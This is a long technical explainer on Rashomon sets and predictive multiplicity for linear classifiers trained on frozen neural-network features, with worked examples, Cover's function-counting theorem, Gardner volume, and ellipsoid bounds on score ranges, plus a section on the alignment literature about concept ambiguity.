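# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity among linear classifiers on frozen features

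## The question and its terms

A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class that fit a dataset almost as well as the best model in that class. These models can still give different predictions on new inputs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Both arise easily when someone trains a linear classifier on the output of a pretrained neural network, a common way to adapt the network to a new task or study what it has learned. Often only a few dozen labeled examples are available, and a great many classifiers fit them.

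Suppose someone wants to tell wolves from dogs using twenty labeled photographs, in which every wolf stands on snow and every dog stands on grass. An image network, trained earlier on other pictures, turns each photograph into a vector of several hundred numbers. The network's weights stay fixed, so these vectors are called *frozen features*. A *linear head* is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, sometimes with a constant added. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and any constant, and classifies the photograph as a wolf if the total is positive. When researchers train a head to find out what the network represents, they call it a *probe*.

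Suppose one direction in the frozen features tracks the animal (a = +1 for a wolf, −1 for a dog) and another tracks the ground (b = +1 for snow, −1 for grass). A head that scores by a alone, by b alone, or by any mixture t·a + (1 − t)·b classifies all twenty labeled photographs correctly, because a and b are equal on each of them and the score equals a for every t. For a new photograph of a wolf on grass, a = 1 and b = −1, so the score is 2t − 1. Heads with t above one half classify it as a wolf and heads with t below one half classify it as a dog, though both groups fit the twenty labels equally well.

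The formal definitions follow this picture closely. Write z for a frozen feature vector, y for its label (+1 or −1) and w for the weights of the head, so that the score is w·z. The *training loss* L(w) measures how badly the head fits the labels. A usual choice is the logistic loss, the average over the n labeled examples of log(1 + exp(−y w·z)). Let ŵ be the head with the lowest loss. For a *tolerance* ε, the Rashomon set contains every w with

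L(w) ≤ L(ŵ) + ε.

The *version space* is a simpler object: all heads with y w·z > 0 on every labeled example, that is, all heads that make no mistake. One misclassified example contributes at least (log 2)/n to the logistic loss, so if L(ŵ) + ε lies below that figure, the whole Rashomon set sits inside the version space. (When some head separates the classes perfectly, longer weight vectors keep lowering the logistic loss forever. Practitioners therefore cap or penalize the length of w, and ŵ is the best head under that restriction.)

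The labels come from the *source data*, and the classifier later runs on the *target data*. The *mix rate* is the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. For example, if one target photograph in ten shows a wolf on grass or a dog on snow, the mix rate is 10 percent.

### Many equally good models

The name "Rashomon" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into data analysis in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), where he used "Rashomon Effect" for the fact that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. His simplest example is a regression on the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models come within 1 percent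 of the lowest error but differ on which variables matter. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

Breiman was worried about explanation. If many models fit the data, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated it, as Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, called the near-optimal models a Rashomon set and defined it as all models in a class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model chosen in advance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, instead measured the excess loss from the model that fits the training data best, which is the version given above. For the same ε, the set is larger when the reference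 model is mediocre.

The Rashomon set goes by several names. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and found it also called a set of good models, a set of competing models and an ε-level set. They also want the definition to include models that differ in how developers collected or processed the data. The older, narrower definition is enough for linear classifiers on frozen features, because the data and the model class are both fixed.

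Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) moved from conflicting explanations to conflicting predictions in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Their smallest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two diagonally opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four different classifiers do this, each misclassifying a different corner. They are equally accurate, so accuracy gives an analyst no grounds for choosing among them, yet any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points.

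Marx and colleagues allow a tolerance above zero because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use. They count conflicts on the training examples, and their ambiguity and discrepancy metrics summarize those counts. When labels are few and the heads fit all of them, conflicts have to be counted on other inputs. Two heads that classify every labeled photograph correctly cannot conflict on any of those photographs, so any multiplicity between them can appear only on inputs outside the labeled set.

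In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, an analogy that is nearly literal for linear heads. Twenty labeled vectors span at most 20 dimensions, so if the features have 768 dimensions, the weight vector w can change in at least 748 independent directions without changing any score on the labeled data.

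Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the misleading feature improves prediction on the source data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the image may have lacked, so the most accurate predictor had to use it, and retraining would have produced the same defect. In the wolf example, however, a head that relies on the animal fits as well as one that relies on the snow, so a pipeline that selects only for accuracy may return either. D'Amour and colleagues report that pipelines that differ only in their random seed can produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts.

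### Which concept did the labels mean?

A second line of work reached the same problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It grew around a story about a neural network trained to detect tanks. In the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, researchers for the US Army trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly classified another 100 photographs held back from training, but the Pentagon found in its own tests that it did no better than chance. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny days.

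The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict one another on nearly every detail. In different versions, the network learned the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way someone had developed the film. The story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, when he speculated about what an early network might have picked up. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the 2016 wolves-on-snow classifier badly to see whether people would notice, though writers retell that case as an accident.

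The story still describes something that could happen, and Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI deliberately recreated it. They fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The fine-tuned model separated the training images perfectly but confused tanks and forests in images where brightness was not linked to the label. Their software produced a second interpretation of the labels, and the images on which the two interpretations disagreed most made the difference clear. The post includes example images but no error rates, so it shows that the ambiguity can occur but provides little evidence of how often.

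*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the tanks as its opening example of *inductive ambiguity identification*, the problem of training a system to notice when the labels leave the classification of a new input badly underdetermined, and to ask. One approach it describes comes from active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data well, looks for an image on which these hypotheses disagree, and requests a label for it. In the paper's example, all the American tanks appear under cloud, so a labeled picture of an American tank in sunshine would resolve the disagreement. The set of remaining hypotheses is a version space, or a Rashomon set if the learner tolerates some misfit.

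An article on Arbital, an explainer site for alignment ideas, warns that ordinary querying can refine the wrong concept. If brightness fits the labels as well as "tank" does, a learner would probably find brightness first because it is very simple. It would then show the user fields of pixels at intermediate brightness to locate the exact threshold. The user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the learner would end up with a precise boundary for brightness. The user needed a learner that could detect the second plausible concept behind the labels. Similarly, searching near the boundary of one good linear head does not replace finding a good head with a different direction.

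Stuart Armstrong, one of the three who staged the tank story, generalizes the problem with two terms that he explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. *Model splintering* happens when the features on which someone built a goal or a category stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to cases where this has happened. In his toy example, smiling faces carry the printed word "happy" and unsmiling ones the word "sad", until images turn up with the wrong word on them (he and his colleagues built a benchmark on this pattern). A concept may have one obvious extension or several. For example, the everyday idea of "temperature" can be extended to a quantity in thermodynamics or to the feeling of heat. Armstrong doubts that theory will settle how often extrapolation succeeds, and thinks it is mostly a matter for experiment. In terms of linear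 heads, the animal head and the background head give the same score on every labeled photograph, and splintering begins with the first photograph on which their scores differ.

### Novelty, concept ambiguity and differences without a name

Taylor and colleagues treat inductive ambiguity and the general problem of handling unfamiliar data as the same technical challenge. For heads on frozen features, the two are better kept separate, because an input can be unfamiliar or ambiguous without being both.

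*Novelty* is how far an input lies from the labeled data, regardless of how the candidate concepts classify it. Armstrong's example is a car in a color nobody has seen on a car before, which is still a car under every plausible meaning of the word. *Concept ambiguity* means that two or more meaningful concepts fit the labels but classify the new input differently. The wolf on grass and the unsmiling face with "happy" printed across it are both ambiguous in this sense. Neither need be very novel, since the wolf, the grass, the face and the word have all appeared in training.

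Heads can also disagree for no reason that a person could name. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two handwritten digits, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A classifier could use any of hundreds, because a single curve of one zero, such as the upper left or the upper right, is enough to tell the classes apart. Two heads that rely on different curves can disagree about a badly drawn zero, though no user intended the labels to refer to either curve. According to Armstrong, which of these differences deserve attention depends on which features actually predict different labels in the unlabeled data.

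This complicates any inference from the size of the Rashomon set. A novelty detector may flag the repainted car and miss the wolf on grass. Disagreement among good heads flags the wolf on grass, but also the badly drawn zero. If the set contains a head for each candidate concept, its heads disagree on every concept-ambiguous input, but they can also disagree on other inputs. The share of inputs on which they disagree is therefore an upper bound on the share that are concept-ambiguous among those candidates, and possibly a very loose one.

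### Why freeze the network

Nobody knows how to compute the full Rashomon set of a neural network. Fisher and colleagues left the computation open for model classes, including neural networks, in which even finding the best model is an unsolved problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the exact set as generally intractable and works with an "empirical" set, the near-optimal models that particular training runs reach. Such a sample can reveal disagreement but cannot rule it out. According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), exact or approximate methods had appeared for simpler classes such as decision trees and risk scores, but only for binary classification of tabular data.

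Freezing the features removes the main obstacle. The score w·z is linear in w, and the logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so L is convex in w: its graph has no separate valleys. Take two heads w and v in the Rashomon set and any t between 0 and 1. Then

L(t·w + (1 − t)·v) ≤ t·L(w) + (1 − t)·L(v) ≤ L(ŵ) + ε,

and every blend of the two heads belongs to the set as well. The set is a single convex piece, which under a further approximation becomes an ellipsoid.

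Convexity also gives a direct test of whether heads in the set disagree on a new input z. The test computes the lowest and highest scores w·z that any head in the set assigns to z. Each computation optimizes a linear function over a convex set, which standard software does reliably. If the lowest score is negative and the highest is positive, the set contains heads for both answers. If both scores have the same sign, every head in the set gives the same answer, including heads that no training run would find. Finding the head that changes the most answers across thousands of inputs is harder, because maximizing the number of changed answers is not a convex problem.

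The convenience depends on measuring fit by a convex loss. Marx and colleagues define their set by the error rate, which is not convex, and need integer programming to search it. They warn that a set defined by a convex substitute for the error rate can overstate or understate how much the most accurate classifiers conflict.

The larger drawback is that a linear head can express only what the frozen features encode linearly. In the square with labels on its diagonals, a rule such as "wolf on snow or dog on grass" is easy to state, but no weighting of a and b computes it. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar limit in Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. A classifier with a variable for the relevance of light could become suitably unsure about a tank in unusual weather, but they say that getting the right variables is quite difficult in practice.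 Agreement within the Rashomon set can therefore mislead. If the pretrained network had encoded the ground and nothing about the animal, every head that fit the twenty labels would call the wolf on grass a dog, and the heads would agree because of the features rather than the labels.

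## Counting the labelings that a linear head can still produce

Linear heads that fit a few labels perfectly can often give the remaining images any labels at all. Suppose a network's frozen features have 512 numbers per image, there are 32 labeled images and 480 unlabeled ones, and the head's weights can be any size. Suppose also that the 512 feature vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If Z is the square matrix with these vectors as its rows, the equation Zw = s has a solution w for every list s of 512 target scores. The first 32 targets can be the known labels, and the other 480 can be any pattern of +1 and −1. The solution is then a head that classifies all the labeled images correctly and gives the unlabeled images exactly that pattern. All 2^480 patterns, about 3 × 10^144, are therefore consistent with the known labels.

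All these heads give the labeled images the same 32 scores, so they have the same training loss, and any tolerance includes either all of them or none in the Rashomon set.

A linear head can give a single new image either label under a weaker condition, which is that the image's feature vector has a nonzero component u orthogonal to every labeled vector. Adding c·u to the weights changes the new image's score by c times the squared length of u and leaves the labeled images' scores unchanged, so a suitable c produces either label. With only 32 labeled images in 512 dimensions, almost any image that is not an exact copy of a labeled one has such a component.

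Very few of the 2^480 patterns can correspond to a concept that a person would name. There are fewer than 10^74 descriptions of up to 50 characters in a 30-character alphabet, so short descriptions could pick out at most about one pattern in 10^70. The count shows how little the labels constrain the head, but it doesn't show that two meaningful concepts both fit the labels.

### Cover's function-counting theorem

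The argument above fails once there are more images than features, because at most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number of labelings that remain possible in that case. Cover (1964) proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, though it is usually dated to a 1965 paper. He credited several earlier authors and traced their method to Ludwig Schläfli. Cover allowed any fixed set of measurements to turn a pattern into a vector before the linear step, so the theorem applies directly to frozen features.

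The theorem requires the N points to be in *general position*, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. A linear head can then produce exactly

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

of the 2^N possible labelings. This is for heads without a constant. A constant acts as one more feature that always equals 1, so it raises d by one.

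The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Take a labeling of N points that some head produces, and add a new point. That head already gives the new point one label or the other, so the labeling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some head produces the old labeling and gives the new point a score of zero, since a slight tilt of that head in either direction then gives either label. Heads that score the new point zero form a space of d − 1 dimensions, and they can produce C(N, d−1) labelings of the old points. Therefore

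C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1),

and repeated use of this rule, starting from the two labelings of a single point, gives the formula.

With three features, a head can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings of four points, 2 × (1 + 4 + 6) = 22 of the 32 labelings of five points, and 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 labelings of six points. If the four points are the corners of the square that Marx and colleagues used, with a constant as the third feature, the two missing labelings are those in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. The feature vectors at the ends of one diagonal have the same sum as those at the ends of the other, so no head can give positive scores to the first pair and negative scores to the second.

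When N is at most d, the formula gives 2^N, which matches the linear independence argument. When N = 2d, it gives exactly half of all labelings. The share of labelings a linear head can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than d tails in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which drops quickly as N passes 2d. With 512 features, a head can produce about 99 percent of the labelings of 950 images but only about 1 percent of the labelings of 1,100. Cover called 2d, or two patterns per adjustable weight, the separating capacity.

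The theorem also gives the average number of ways to complete a partial labeling. Suppose n of the N points have labels. Each labeling that a head can produce on all N points extends one of the C(n, d) labelings that a head can produce on those n, so the average number of completions is C(N, d)/C(n, d). For N = 6, n = 2 and d = 3, this is 32/4 = 8 of the 16 conceivable labelings of the other four points. In the example with 512 features and 32 labels, adding 512 more unlabeled images brings N to 1,024, and on average half of all labelings of the 992 unlabeled images remain possible.

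A particular set of labels may leave more or fewer completions than average. With two features, suppose a third point's vector is the sum of the vectors of two labeled points. If both labels are positive, the third point must be positive too, but if they differ, the head can give it either label.

### When a new image has only one possible label

Cover called a new point *ambiguous* if one head that fits all the labels classifies it as positive and another classifies it as negative. The proof of the counting theorem already contains the probability of this. Of the C(N, d) labelings that a head can produce on N points, C(N, d−1) leave the new point open. If each of these labelings is equally likely, the new point is ambiguous with probability

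C(N, d−1) / C(N, d).

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate this result and give its limit for large d. Cover's report has d + 1 in place of d because its version is for heads with a constant. In the limit, the probability is close to 1 while N is below 2d and close to 1/(N/d − 1) beyond that. It falls slowly, to one half at three labels per feature and one tenth at eleven. For 512 features, it reaches one tenth at 5,632 labels, and with 32 labels it is exactly 1.

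Cover found that, for random labels, a linear classifier's response to a new point can remain ambiguous even after a large number of training points, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. With three labeled points per feature, a linear head can fit almost no random labelings, but when it does fit one, half of all new points are still ambiguous.

The ambiguity metric is the share of inputs whose predicted label some competing model changes. If the competing models are all the heads in the version space, Cover's probability is the expected ambiguity on new inputs. This assumes that the features are in general position and that the labels are drawn at random from all the labelings a head could produce.

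### Gardner's volume

Counting treats a labeling that almost every head produces the same as one that very few heads produce. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner measured this difference in papers from 1987 and 1988 by calculating the sizes of regions in the space of weight vectors. Each labeled image divides that space into two halves according to the sign of the score, so N images cut it into the C(N, d) regions that Cover counted. Each region is the version space of one labeling.

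Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no classification, so only the direction of w matters. The *Gardner volume* is the fraction of directions that fit all n labels. The first label always removes half of them. Each direction produces one of the 2^n labelings, so the average fraction per labeling is exactly 2^(−n). A few labelings with large volumes can dominate that average, so Gardner averaged the logarithm of the volume, which gives the size for a typical labeling. Her derivation used several copies of the same head, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, obtained the same results by adding one pattern or one weight at a time and calculating what changed.

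For random patterns and labels, the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of features at any fixed ratio of labels to features below capacity, according to *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron* (2021). The volume reaches zero at two labels per feature, which agrees with Cover's count. The calculation also gives the *overlap*, the cosine of the angle between two heads chosen at random from those that fit. According to *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022), the overlap is near 0 when there are few labels and rises to 1 at capacity, where all the remaining heads point in the same direction.

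Even when very few heads fit the labels, those that do can point in very different directions. Suppose the 32 labeled feature vectors are all at right angles to one another. Each label then halves the set of directions, so only one direction in about 4.3 billion fits all of them. But the labels fix only the signs of 32 coordinates of w and leave the other 480 free. The overlap between two random fitting heads is about (2/π) × 32/512, or 0.04, which is an angle of almost 88 degrees. If a new image's feature vector is equally likely to point in any direction, these two heads disagree on it about 49 percent of the time. Cover's result shows only that some pair of fitting heads disagrees on the new image, while the volume calculation shows that, for features like these, such disagreement is common.

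Volume also distinguishes random labels from labels that follow a rule. Take two images whose feature vectors are 10 degrees apart in a plane. A head can give them any of the four labelings, but heads that give both images the same label make up 340 of the 360 degrees of possible directions, and heads that split them only 20. The same effect appears in high dimensions. *Multifractal analysis of perceptron learning with errors* reports that a random labeling almost always falls in a region of the size Gardner calculated, yet all such regions together fill a negligible part of the space. Labels produced by a randomly chosen "teacher" head fall in a larger region. The heads that fit a real rule can therefore take up more of the space than Gardner's figure for random labels suggests.

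### Correlated features and real labels

Cover's assumptions are least realistic where frozen features are most useful, because a good pretrained network gives similar images similar features and people do not label images at random. Cover set aside the "bunching" of patterns by category and the tendency of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the classes. A 37steps blog post, *curse of dimensionality*, objects that equally probable labelings never occur in practice and calls theories built on them "almost of no use to pattern recognition." This is a fair objection to using Cover's ambiguity formula to make predictions about a real dataset. It does not apply to the argument from linear independence, which holds for every labeling and needs no probabilities.

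Häberle and Bölcskei replace the assumption of general position with the assumption that every set of s feature vectors is linearly independent, but some larger sets are not. If all the vectors together span r dimensions, a head can produce more than C(N, s) labelings but fewer than C(N, r). For example, suppose the fourth of four vectors in three dimensions is the sum of the first two. Whenever the head gives the first two vectors the same label, it must give the fourth that label too, so 12 labelings remain instead of 14.

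They also show that the capacity is twice the smallest dimension spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. If the features of some fixed share of images lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at most 100, however many features the network has. Data with few underlying degrees of freedom can still have a high capacity if it lies on a curved surface that spans many dimensions.

These counts are fragile because a tiny amount of noise in every feature puts the vectors back in general position and restores Cover's full count. But the heads that depend on this noise need very large weights, so the length of w, its *norm*, distinguishes them from the others.

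Let K be the N × N matrix of inner products between the feature vectors, K = ZZ′, and let y be the list of target scores. Any part of w at right angles to all the feature vectors adds length without changing a score. The shortest solution is therefore a weighted sum of the feature vectors, w = Z′a. Its scores are ZZ′a = Ka, so a = K⁻¹y, and its norm is

‖w‖ = √(y′ K⁻¹ y).

If two feature vectors have length 1 and inner product 0.98, a linear head must have a weight norm of about 1 to score both +1. To score one +1 and the other −1, it must have a norm of 10, because the vectors are only 0.2 apart and the scores must be 2 apart.

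Now take eight images in two groups of four. Within a group, every pair of vectors has an inner product of 0.98, and vectors from different groups are at right angles. The eight vectors are linearly independent, so without a norm limit a head can produce all 256 labelings. Suppose the norm may not exceed 2 and every image must score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. (Without a minimum score, a norm limit would exclude no labelings, since shrinking w preserves the sign of every score.) Any head that splits a group needs a norm of at least 10, while the four labelings that keep both groups whole need a norm of only about 1.4. If one image in each group is already labeled, these constraints reduce the number of possible labelings of the other six from 64 to 1.

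A norm limit is much less effective when the features have no such structure. If the d features are independent standard normal variables, the average squared norm needed to attain N scores of ±1 is N/(d − N − 1). With 512 features, fitting 32 labels takes a norm of about 0.26, while fitting an arbitrary labeling takes about 1 for 256 images and about 7 for 500. At 512 images, as in the opening example, the average squared norm is infinite. A norm limit of 1.3, five times what the 32 labels require, excludes most of the 2^480 patterns but still allows nearly every labeling of 224 additional images.

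Gardner's method gives a similar figure. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) presents a version that fixes the norm and requires every example to have a margin of at least κ, which is equivalent to requiring scores of at least 1 with a norm of at most 1/κ. For random patterns, the capacity per feature is then 1/[(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)], where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. It equals 2 at κ = 0 and about 0.52 at κ = 1. With 512 features, a norm limit of 1 (κ = 1) lowers the capacity from 1,024 images to about 266.

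Practitioners usually impose such a limit through a penalty on the weights. The penalty removes heads that rely on small differences between similar images but can leave heads that rely on a second concept. In the wolf example, with a and b as the only two features, the head t·a + (1 − t)·b has a norm of √(t² + (1 − t)²). The animal head and the ground head both have a norm of 1, though they disagree about a wolf on grass. The fitting head with the smallest norm, about 0.71, has t = ½ and gives the wolf on grass a score of exactly zero. Any norm limit loose enough to admit another fitting head admits heads that assign the wolf on grass to each class.

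## The shape and size of the near-optimal set

Counting labelings only records whether a head fits the labels. With a penalty on the weights, each head instead has a total loss, and the heads whose total loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum form a region of weight space. This region is exactly an ellipsoid for squared loss and approximately one for logistic loss. From this shape, we can calculate how much near-optimal heads can disagree on any input and how much of weight space they fill.

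### The ellipsoid

The penalized loss of a head w is

L(w) = (average loss on the n labeled examples) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared loss on one example is ½(w·z − y)², and the logistic loss is the same as before. In both cases the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

H = Z′WZ/n + λI.

Here Z has the labeled feature vectors as its rows, I is the identity matrix, and W is a diagonal matrix with one entry per labeled example. Each entry is 1 for squared loss and p(1 − p) for logistic loss, where p is the probability that the head assigns to the positive class for that example. Under logistic loss, an example therefore adds the most curvature when p is near 1/2 and almost none when p is near 0 or 1.

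At the best head ŵ, the slope of L is zero in every direction. Squared loss has no derivatives beyond the second, so any other head has a loss of exactly

L(w) = L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)′H(w − ŵ),

and the Rashomon set contains the heads with

½(w − ŵ)′H(w − ŵ) ≤ ε.

This set is an ellipsoid centered at ŵ. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of H, and an axis with eigenvalue h has half-length √(2ε/h), so the set extends farther in directions where the loss rises more slowly. If the labeled vectors have no component in some direction, h equals λ and only the penalty limits how far the set extends that way. With 32 labeled vectors and 512 features, there are at least 480 such directions.

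Logistic loss has nonzero derivatives beyond the second, and its near-optimal classifiers have no closed-form description, as Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. Their models sort each variable into bins and add up one weight per variable, which makes them linear heads on features that record the bins. The paper approximates the loss with a second-order Taylor expansion around the best head, which gives the same inequality.

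Papers in this area use different constants, so the same tolerance may mean different things in different papers. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves out both factors of one half, which doubles every loss and therefore doubles the tolerance that describes the same set. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) averages the loss but does not divide Z′WZ by n in the Hessian. With 32 labels, this multiplies the labels' contribution to the curvature by 32 without changing the penalty's. The ellipsoid is then up to 5.7 times too narrow in the directions that the labels constrain and unchanged in the others. All the calculations below use H as defined above.

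### The range of scores for one input

The ellipsoid gives the highest and lowest scores that near-optimal heads can assign to a new input z. Let v = H^(1/2)(w − ŵ), a change of coordinates that turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ε). The score becomes

w·z = ŵ·z + v·(H^(−1/2)z).

The first term is the best head's score and doesn't depend on v. The second is largest when v points the same way as H^(−1/2)z and reaches the edge of the ball, where it equals √(2ε) times the length of H^(−1/2)z. The scores therefore run from

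ŵ·z − √(2ε z′H⁻¹z) to ŵ·z + √(2ε z′H⁻¹z).

Turbal and colleagues prove this for the lowest score and show that the head ŵ − √(2ε) H⁻¹z/√(z′H⁻¹z) attains it. They apply the result to neural networks by freezing every layer except the last, so their z is a frozen feature vector, as it is here. Their aim is to recommend changes that would reverse a decision, such as a refused loan, under every near-optimal model. Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations, about 130 million for 512 features, but is done only once. Each new input then takes about d² operations, or 260,000.

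An input is *contested* if its range includes both positive and negative scores.

The wolf example is small enough to work through in full. Let the first feature track the animal and the second the ground, and let both take any real value. The labeled inputs are (1, 1), a wolf on snow with label +1, and (−1, −1), a dog on grass with label −1. With squared loss, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the Hessian is

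H = [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalue is 2.1 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). The best head solves Hŵ = Z′y/n = (1, 1), which gives ŵ = (0.476, 0.476). The Rashomon set is an ellipse around that point, with a half-length of 0.22 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

For the wolf on snow, (1, 1), the best head's score is 0.95 and z′H⁻¹z = 2/2.1 = 0.95. The half-width is √(0.1 × 0.95) = 0.31, so the range is 0.64 to 1.26. For a wolf on grass, (1, −1), the best head's score is 0 and z′H⁻¹z = 2/0.1 = 20, so the range is −1.41 to 1.41. The input (5, 5) has the same features as the wolf on snow, but five times as strong. The best head's score is 4.76 and z′H⁻¹z = 50/2.1 = 23.8, so the range is 3.22 to 6.30.

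Within the ellipse, the head (1.18, −0.23) gives the wolf on grass its highest score. It scores both labeled photographs exactly as the best head does, so all of its extra loss comes from the penalty. The ellipse also contains (1, 0), which uses only the animal, and (0, 1), which uses only the ground. Each has a loss of 0.05, compared with the minimum of 0.024 and the limit of 0.074 set by the tolerance.

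### Novelty and conflict

z′H⁻¹z is a natural measure of novelty. It grows with the length of the feature vector, and fastest in directions where the labeled vectors vary least. Turbal and colleagues show that, for inputs of a fixed length, the range is narrowest when the input points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. In the wolf example that direction is (1, 1), and all the labeled photographs lie along it.

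By this measure the wolf on grass and the input (5, 5) are about equally novel, at 20 and 23.8, yet only the wolf on grass is contested. Novelty determines the width of the range, but an input is contested only if the width exceeds the distance of the best score from zero. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest tolerance at which some head in the ellipsoid scores the input zero:

(ŵ·z)² / (2 z′H⁻¹z).

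Multiplying an input by 5 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 25, so the required tolerance stays the same. This is expected because a head without a constant gives an input and its positive multiples the same label. For (1, 1) and (5, 5), the required tolerance is 0.476, almost ten times the tolerance in the example. For the wolf on grass it is zero, so any positive tolerance makes that photograph contested. Even an input with little novelty can be contested if its best score is near zero. For example, (0.1, −0.1) has z′H⁻¹z = 0.2, and its scores range from −0.14 to 0.14.

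Suppose the network has a third feature, which responds to glare on the camera lens and equals zero in every labeled photograph. The best head gives it no weight. Only the penalty constrains this weight, so the Hessian's third eigenvalue, in the direction of this feature, is 0.1. A wolf on snow with strong glare, (1, 1, 3), still scores 0.95 under the best head, but z′H⁻¹z rises to about 91, and the range of scores widens to [−2.06, 3.97].

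| Input (animal, ground, glare) | Best score | z′H⁻¹z | Range of scores | Contested at ε = 0.05 | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 to 1.26 | no | 0.476 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.76 | 23.8 | 3.22 to 6.30 | no | 0.476 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 20 | −1.41 to 1.41 | yes | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0.95 | 91.0 | −2.06 to 3.97 | yes | 0.005 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 0 | 20 | −1.41 to 1.41 | yes | 0 |

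The wolf in the glare is contested, but not because of a rival concept, since nobody who labeled these photographs could have meant "glare." A threshold on the width or on the required tolerance cannot, in general, separate such cases from conflicts between rival concepts. The input (0, 0, 1.41), a photograph with glare and neither animal nor ground, has the same best score, novelty and range as the wolf on grass. H has the same curvature in the glare direction as in the direction that separates animal from ground, because the labeled photographs do not vary in either direction.

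The width can therefore show whether all near-optimal heads agree on an input or some of them conflict, and it can show that a very novel input is still safe to classify. However, it cannot show whether a conflict is between two concepts or over a feature that the labels did not constrain.

One can test a candidate concept by checking whether a head that uses only that concept belongs to the set. The ground passes this test, as shown above. Glare fails, because a head that uses only glare gives every labeled photograph a score of zero and has a loss of at least 0.5. The near-optimal heads that respond to glare add it to a rule that uses the animal, the ground or both. The test needs a list of directions that correspond to concepts, and neither the labels nor the ellipsoid provides one.

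In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, Zhong and colleagues found a case like the glare feature. Their fitted model had a sudden dip in predicted risk in one bin of PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. They drew 10,000 models from their approximation of the Rashomon set. The curve dipped at the same place in 7,012 of them, but jumped upward in some of the others. Only about 0.012 percent of the data fell in that bin, so even a large change in its weight barely altered the loss.

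### Worst-case heads and typical heads

The range describes the two most extreme heads for each input, and a different pair is extreme for each one. A typical member of the set behaves much less dramatically. Suppose someone draws a head uniformly from the ellipsoid. In the coordinates v, this is a uniform draw from a ball, and the component of such a draw along any fixed direction has a standard deviation equal to the radius divided by √(d + 2). The score of any input therefore varies around the best score with a standard deviation of

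√(2ε z′H⁻¹z) / √(d + 2).

This is half the half-width with two features and about 1/23 of it with 512 features, where the scores closely follow a normal distribution.

The difference matters when the best score lies well inside the range but away from zero. With 512 features, if the best score is 10 percent of the half-width, the input is contested but only about 1 percent of random heads reverse its label. If the best score is half of the half-width, the input is still contested, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ random heads reverse its label. Random sampling would not find such a head in practice, but the formula above gives its weights directly.

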